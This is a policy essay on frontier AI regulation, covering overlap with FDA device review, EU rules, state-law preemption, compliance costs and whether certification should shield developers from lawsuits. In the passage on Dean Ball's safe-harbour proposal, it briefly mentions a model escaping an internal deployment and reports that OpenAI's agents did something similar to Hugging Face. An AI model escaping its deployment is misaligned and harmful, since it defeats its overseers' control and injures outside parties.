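The reviews could also conflict. Suppose the frontier body tells the developer to block detailed answers about dangerous pathogens. A crude filter might then stop the model from mentioning anthrax to a doctor, even when a chest X-ray shows signs of it. The safeguard would reduce the risk of terrorists misusing the model but make the tool less useful in a hospital. Medical users would need an exception, and neither regulator could arrange it well alone.

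### When the developer updates the model

Suppose the developer submits an updated model on 1 December 2027 and releases it on 31 December. The toolmaker then takes 30 days to retest its product. If the change could significantly affect the tool's safety or effectiveness, the toolmaker needs a new FDA clearance, which would arrive on 29 April 2028 under the same 90-day target. By then the developer may have released something newer. The toolmaker can avoid this by staying on the old version, but only while the developer keeps running it.

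The FDA and a frontier regulator would also disagree about which updates matter. The July FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Adding web browsing might qualify, even though it makes no difference to a tool that never browses. A small change in training that made the model more hesitant about X-rays might need FDA clearance but no frontier review. The bill requires only a new public report after a substantial modification, so the delay would come from the FDA unless Congress passed a stricter law.

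Congress gave the FDA explicit power in 2022 to approve some updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, the test for each one and the result needed to pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In the example, the tool could switch to the updated model on 30 January instead of 29 April.

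Manufacturers have used these plans for fairly narrow software, and a new frontier model would be harder to fit into one. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. Nobody would know in June how December's model would differ. The toolmaker could instead promise to use a new version only if it matched the old one on the same 5,000 X-rays, but the FDA would have to be willing to approve that test without knowing what the change would be.

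FDA clearance would not protect the hospital if the government halted the model itself. Under the July bill, an emergency order would also cover fine-tuned versions unless the secretary of commerce said otherwise. The secretary could limit the order to particular users or purposes, and should probably exempt hospitals when the danger doesn't come from their use of the model.

### Combined reviews, deadlines and foreign approvals

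The European Union's AI Act is meant to spare manufacturers a second assessment. A medical device that needs outside certification goes to a private body, and the same body is supposed to check the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The manufacturer can put everything in one technical file. The developer of the underlying frontier model remains responsible for duties concerning the model, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them.

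This arrangement has almost no track record. The rules for AI in such products were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. A month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the act's direct requirements, which suggests that it considered even a combined assessment too burdensome. The certification bodies were also short of capacity. They had fallen so far behind under Europe's 2017 device law that legislators extended its deadlines in 2023, to 2027 or 2028 for many older devices. Combining two reviews saves little time if few organisations can do the combined one, and qualified evaluators of frontier models are even scarcer.

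American workplace-safety law has gone further and removed the second approval. Since 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised private laboratories that certify electrical equipment and some other products. A manufacturer chooses one laboratory, passes its tests and puts the laboratory's mark on the product. OSHA checks the laboratories instead of testing each product again, and local electrical inspectors generally accept the same marks. The system has lasted largely because the laboratories test against detailed published standards, such as limits on how hot a power supply may get. Frontier AI testing has no comparable standards yet, so an agency that accepted a testing laboratory's mark would have to trust the laboratory's judgment much more.

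A deadline limits delay even when reviews stay separate, but legislators have to decide what happens if a review isn't finished in time. Under American merger law, companies can usually complete a deal if officials have not asked for more information within 30 days. Under the same rule, a developer could release a dangerous frontier model because the examiners were too busy to review it. Deadlines can also make examiners careless. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

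Countries can avoid some repetition by accepting one another's work. The United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan all use a single audit of a medical device maker's quality controls, but each still decides for itself whether to allow the device. Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute could share the results of a test of a frontier model's hacking ability, and an American body could use them without repeating the test. Biological tests would be harder to share because the questions themselves may be secret.

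### The fight over state law

The dispute over state rules has been much more bitter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a ban on such laws to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a shorter freeze in June 2026. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people deploy and use AI. According to Tech Times, Trahan's office said the freeze would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and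 parts of another on labelling AI content. The office also said that the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which critics saw as little different from abolishing them.

Lawyers would have disputed the line between development and deployment. Insurance Journal reported that the draft would stop states from requiring tests before a model's release. But the text also protected state laws on "offering" AI products, so a state could have rewritten a testing rule as a condition of sale and argued that it was still valid.

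The draft's timing could also have left a gap in audits. Developers would have had up to a year to hire their first federal auditor, and the audit duty would have expired after three years along with the freeze. States could therefore have been unable to require audits for three years while federal law required them for only two. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised the draft for setting a national standard. Public Citizen objected that it left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to provide it. The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should reject the draft as written but pass a similar bill that displaced fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat more power.

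The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covered fewer subjects but had no expiry date. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what this clause targeted. States would have kept their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, with some limits. According to Trahan's office, that won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June version.

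One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The July bill seems to leave a gap in incident reporting. Its ban on state rules refers to any "AI model", but the federal reporting duty applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations. If a smaller developer lost control of a model, it might not have to tell anyone.

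Obernolte wants a uniform standard because it would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". His concern is reasonable, because a frontier developer can't easily train a separate model for Illinois, so the strictest large state may set the rules for the whole country. But a uniform federal rule can also be weak, and states passed binding frontier laws while Congress was still drafting. The revision Trahan published in November therefore treats federal rules as a minimum and keeps stronger state laws.

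That choice brings back the risk of duplicate paperwork, but California's frontier-model law already has a remedy. The state can designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to or stricter than its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then meets California's reporting requirement too. Illinois could accept federal audits in the same way. This seems better than a freeze or full duplication, because a state gives up its own procedure only once a federal one is working.

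The administration has discouraged state AI rules without any new statute. In December 2025 Trump said he would withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws his officials considered obstructive. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state Senate after a letter from the administration. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator.

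### What duplication might cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost an American company to satisfy two AI regulators. The June draft would have ordered a federal study of laws that directly affect AI innovation, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill does not include this study.

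The closest available cost estimates depend heavily on who produced them. In 2021, researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated for the European Commission that a company with no existing system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on a quality-management system for high-risk AI, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, used their work to predict that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The researchers objected that the think tank had misread their figures, which assumed that companies were not already doing any of the required work.

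In a 2010 survey supported by industry groups, American device makers reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device to market, including $24 million on work linked to the FDA. A careful company would have done much of that work anyway, so the $24 million overstates the cost added by regulation.

A rough calculation suggests that repeated audits would not be the main expense. If an extra audit for Illinois took five engineers three months, at the $1 million a year that Mark Thomas expects good engineers to earn, it would cost $1.25 million. The Illinois law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so the audit would cost each of them less than 0.25% of a year's revenue.

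Delay could hurt a small company more. If the toolmaker expected $24 million in first-year sales, waiting a month for the frontier review would postpone about $2 million of sales while it kept paying its staff. It could avoid that loss if the law let it begin work on the model during the 30-day review.

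## Whether certification should shield a company from lawsuits

A developer that has waited a month for a certificate will want it to help its defense in court. Suppose a certified model helps a criminal write software that steals $200 million from thousands of savers. The savers sue, arguing that the developer was careless to release the model with such weak safeguards.

The law could ignore the certificate, so that the jury judges the developer's care as if no examiner had seen the model. It could instead treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care and let the jury decide how much weight to give it. A stronger version is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the developer was careful until the plaintiffs produce evidence that it wasn't. Or the law could make the certificate a safe harbour, so the judge would dismiss the case however careless the developer had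 been.

American courts generally use the weak version when a statute doesn't specify how compliance affects lawsuits. A company can tell the jury that it followed a safety regulation, but the jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. If legislators create a certificate without addressing lawsuits, courts will probably treat it the same way.

### Dean Ball's proposal

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the fullest case for a safe harbour. Ball was then a fellow at several policy organisations, including Fathom, which was promoting a similar bill in California and hoped to become a certifier.

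Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members once a year, and as long as a developer stayed certified, nobody could sue it in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

The protection would not apply to a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the body's rules. It would not cover claims under consumer-protection or civil-rights law, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from an internal deployment and injures outsiders. This is close to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face the following year, so the class action over that breach could go ahead. The Tumbler Ridge families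 would be in a much weaker position because the killer was a user, so they would probably have to prove gross negligence or recklessness.

Ball compares frontier models to electricity and the telephone. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, though people can sue a power company whose badly maintained line starts a fire. He thinks foreseeability, which limits liability for most products, would hardly limit it for AI, because intelligence is involved in everything people do and a court could call almost any misuse of a model foreseeable.

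Ball also worries that plaintiffs would sue whoever had the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus had hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm. He also fears that juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Ball cites estimates that about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal programme for people injured by vaccines.

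AI developers differ from utilities in two ways that weaken the comparison. A phone company carries a fraudster's words, but a model may write them, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. That regulation is mandatory, while developers could opt out of the regulation Ball proposes.

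Because Ball's scheme is voluntary, he has to give developers a reason to join, and the safe harbour is the main one. That argument doesn't apply if certification is compulsory, as it would be under Mark Thomas's plan, because developers would have to join anyway. Ball himself suggests that a certificate's effect on a developer's reputation might matter more to the developer than an ordinary government fine. If so, even a voluntary scheme might attract members while offering them less protection than his does.

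### A careless certifier

Suppose a lenient body certifies the model in the example without noticing that its safeguards fail one time in 50. The examination then does nothing to prevent the theft, and the certificate stops the savers from suing. They could still try to prove gross negligence, but the developer would reply that a licensed expert had approved its work.

Ball anticipates this. If the commission found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid bodies known for leniency. But the penalty might be too harsh to use. With about a dozen frontier developers and perhaps three certifiers, one revocation could expose a third of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's mistake. Ball also doesn't say whether the developer would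 lose its protection for harm that had already happened. If it didn't, the savers whose losses had revealed the certifier's negligence would still get nothing.

Ball offers two milder versions. In one, the safe harbour would cover only smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, a certified developer would get a rebuttable presumption or no protection. In the other, a rebuttable presumption would apply to every tort claim. He expects some developers would then decline to join.

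The $500 million limit is an improvement. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for a $10 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to prevent one. If a disaster would bankrupt the developer anyway, immunity changes its incentives much less. A full safe harbour would therefore weaken deterrence most for harms that are serious but that the developer could still pay for.

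### Medical devices and drugs

American law has shielded some approved medical products from lawsuits and left others exposed. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on its label. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the catheter's design and labelling. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review, and a 1976 statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements to such devices. The Court held that a jury verdict against Medtronic would count as such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

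Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. John Chisholm makes much the same complaint about regulators, so Scalia's argument alone is a weak reason to prefer regulators' judgement to a jury's.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite outcome. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. A jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label had not warned strongly enough against that method. The manufacturer argued that the FDA had approved the label, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. It reasoned that Congress had never barred such suits over drugs and that the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. At least 20 earlier patients had needed amputations after injections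 of the drug. Zephyr Teachout writes in The Capitol Forum that lawsuits like Levine's made drug companies disclose risks that regulators had missed.

The device rule depends heavily on how thorough the review was. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each application for full approval, but only about 20 on each one under the 510(k) route, which is for devices that resemble existing ones. In 1996 the Court allowed suits over a pacemaker part that took the quicker route, because the FDA had checked mainly that it resembled an older product.

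The main obstacle to giving an AI certificate the same force as full approval of a medical device is that examiners can learn less about a frontier model. Time is a smaller obstacle, since ten testers working full time for a month would spend more than 1,200 hours on one. Device manufacturers seeking full approval usually submit clinical trials, and they need permission for later changes that affect safety. Frontier testers have no equivalent of a clinical trial, and developers change their models constantly. A frontier model is more like a drug, because its developer learns about many of its dangers after release and can act on them quickly. The reasoning in *Wyeth* therefore fits AI better than the reasoning in *Riegel*.

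A thorough review can also miss a defect. In 2007 Medtronic withdrew an FDA-approved wire that connected defibrillators to patients' hearts because some were breaking. A federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss the patients' suits in 2009, but Medtronic still agreed in 2010 to pay $268 million in settlements. The shield was therefore incomplete in practice, though the patients were bargaining from a weak position.

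There is little evidence on how these rules affect safety and innovation. The economists Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman studied a related law, passed in 1986, that sharply limited lawsuits over childhood vaccines from 1988. They reported that prices fell and found no sign that vaccines became less safe. This is the best evidence for Ball's side, but vaccine makers still had to satisfy the FDA, and the law used a tax on vaccines to fund compensation for injured children. Ball's plan has no such fund. Adding one would answer part of the objection about careless certifiers, because the savers would recover something even if they couldn't sue.

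Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that lawsuits over a defective product can discourage innovation well beyond the company that made it. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each one. Suppliers then became reluctant to sell to implant makers, and patents on implants fell by about a third compared with patents on other devices. In 1998 Congress protected the suppliers but left the implant makers liable. Anthropic's position in the Manus example resembles DuPont's, although Anthropic has far more control over what its model will do than DuPont had over an implant.

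An older study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation by manufacturers, and very high costs with less. None of this research compares the safety of approved devices before and after *Riegel*, which would be the most useful comparison for AI.

### Using both

Steven Shavell's conditions help decide whether lawsuits or regulation suit a given risk. In a second paper from 1984, he showed that using both can work better than either alone when companies differ in ways a regulator can't see.

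The invented figures below describe two developers. One is nearly bankrupt and has an ordinary model. The other is rich, and its model is unusually dangerous because customers connect it to their bank accounts. Basic precautions cost $10 million a year and full precautions cost $30 million.

| Expected harm per year | No precautions | Basic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $40 million | $15 million | $10 million |
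| Dangerous model | $120 million | $60 million | $20 million |

When the cost of precautions is added to the harm, the ordinary model needs basic precautions, for a total of $25 million a year, and the dangerous model needs full precautions, for a total of $50 million. Suppose a court would make each developer pay for the harm it caused, but the poor developer could pay only a tenth of what it owed. The regulator can't tell which model is more dangerous, so it has to set one standard for both.

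| Rule | Poor developer | Rich developer | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone | None | Full | $90 million |
| Basic standard with a safe harbour | Basic | Basic | $95 million |
| Full standard with a safe harbour | Full | Full | $90 million |
| Basic standard, lawsuits continue | Basic | Full | $75 million |

The standard makes the poor developer take precautions it would otherwise skip because it has little to lose in court. The rich developer knows its model is dangerous, so the threat of lawsuits makes it go beyond the standard. A safe harbour removes the rich developer's incentive to do more than the standard requires, and in this example a basic standard with a safe harbour is worse than no standard at all.

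The example leaves out the mistakes that real courts make. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson concluded in a 1990 paper that a company may take too few precautions or too many when it can't predict what a court will call careless. A minimum standard corrects the problem of too few precautions. They also concluded that a regulator can set a lower standard when companies can still be sued than when the standard is the only safeguard.

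That result matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to write a very good standard for frontier models. A certifier can start with modest requirements and improve them if certified companies can still be sued, but if certification blocks lawsuits, the standard has to be right from the start. Ball could reply that his private bodies would demand more than ordinary care, as in the third row. But then somebody would have to know what full precautions were, and less dangerous developers would overspend on them.

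The economists' case for using both is weaker if lawsuits push developers into wasteful precautions, as Ball fears. A rebuttable presumption would reduce that risk without excusing a developer that knew its certifier had missed something.

### The European Union

The European Union has both an AI Act, which sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt, and a revised Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation afterward. The directive covers AI products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a person who suffers an injury, damage to personal property or a loss of personal data must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

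Safety rules mostly help the victim in these claims. If a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that followed every rule can still lose, because compliance is a defence only if the law required the feature that made the product defective. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence.

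Businesses can't claim under the directive, and neither can people who have only lost money, so it would not help the savers in the earlier example. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier under ordinary negligence rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Businesses and people who have only lost money still depend on the negligence law of whichever country they sue in.

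Europe's combination will probably take years to produce useful evidence, because someone first has to be hurt by a new product and then win or lose in court.

### California's SB 813

The California bill that Fathom sponsored started close to a full safe harbour and ended as a rule about evidence.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
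| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | No protection |
| Signed September 2026 | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The first version of SB 813 went much further than Ball's proposal, protecting even careless and reckless companies and covering businesses that used a certified product as well as its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious problems with their certified AI. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis warns that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in certified products, because their findings might later help prove intent.

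The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that companies didn't need immunity because courts could already consider whether a company had met a good standard. More surprisingly, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet also opposed the bill. They objected to its vague criteria and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, and apparently did not think immunity outweighed these problems.

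Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with the presumption described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The presumption would have done little for developers, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, and any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. The bill stalled in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and McNerney revived it in January 2026.

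Fathom still wanted some legal protection for certified companies. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a refined bill would change the type of protection. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no such protection in the bill's June version, and it proposes the clause on evidence that became law.

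Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, failing to meet a standard also does not create liability by itself. California is therefore more lenient than the EU toward a company that ignores the standard, which makes sense because its scheme is voluntary.

### Shields in other American bills

Some bills have offered protection without requiring an examination. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would have shielded developers from liability for the most serious harms unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Ball's milder version would instead keep liability for the largest harms. PPC Land reports that a developer would have qualified for SB 3444's protection by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which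 would have made developers liable for some injuries to children. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, its audit law.

A bill in Congress, the RISE Act of 2025, would give AI developers conditional immunity for errors their products make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them. VentureBeat describes it as offering limited liability in return for transparency. The bill has not become law and was not written to address catastrophes.

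OpenAI's position seems to have changed since it backed SB 3444. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the federal testing system in the company's June blueprint could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The other requirements would therefore have to be enforced through liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour.

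The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, would go furthest in the other direction. Its model bill would add strict liability for frontier developers on top of existing claims. It would also bar developers from passing the cost to others by contract, and would let victims sue for up to six years after discovering an injury.

The July FRONTIER Act would protect evaluators from lawsuits but does not appear to protect developers. The sponsor's summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists no shield for developers. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a victim suing an evaluator would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, and an evaluator that followed the act and the regulations could not be found to have committed it. The bill's definition of willful misconduct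 comes from a 2005 law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines. Without some protection, few small organisations would dare to evaluate a model that could do a billion dollars of damage. But the case for protecting evaluators depends on victims being able to sue the developer, so Congress should be very reluctant to protect both.

The July bill might unintentionally shield developers from lawsuits. It bars states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as outside audits of catastrophic risk. After *Riegel*, a developer could argue that a jury imposes a new requirement when it finds that a federally approved safeguard was inadequate. The bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, which should defeat this argument in an ordinary negligence case, but a developer facing a billion-dollar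 claim would still make it.

The 1966 federal car-safety law says that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law. In 2000, the Supreme Court still barred a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Drafters of an AI certification law who want lawsuits to continue should therefore also say that a jury may find a certified developer careless for choosing a safeguard that the evaluators had accepted.
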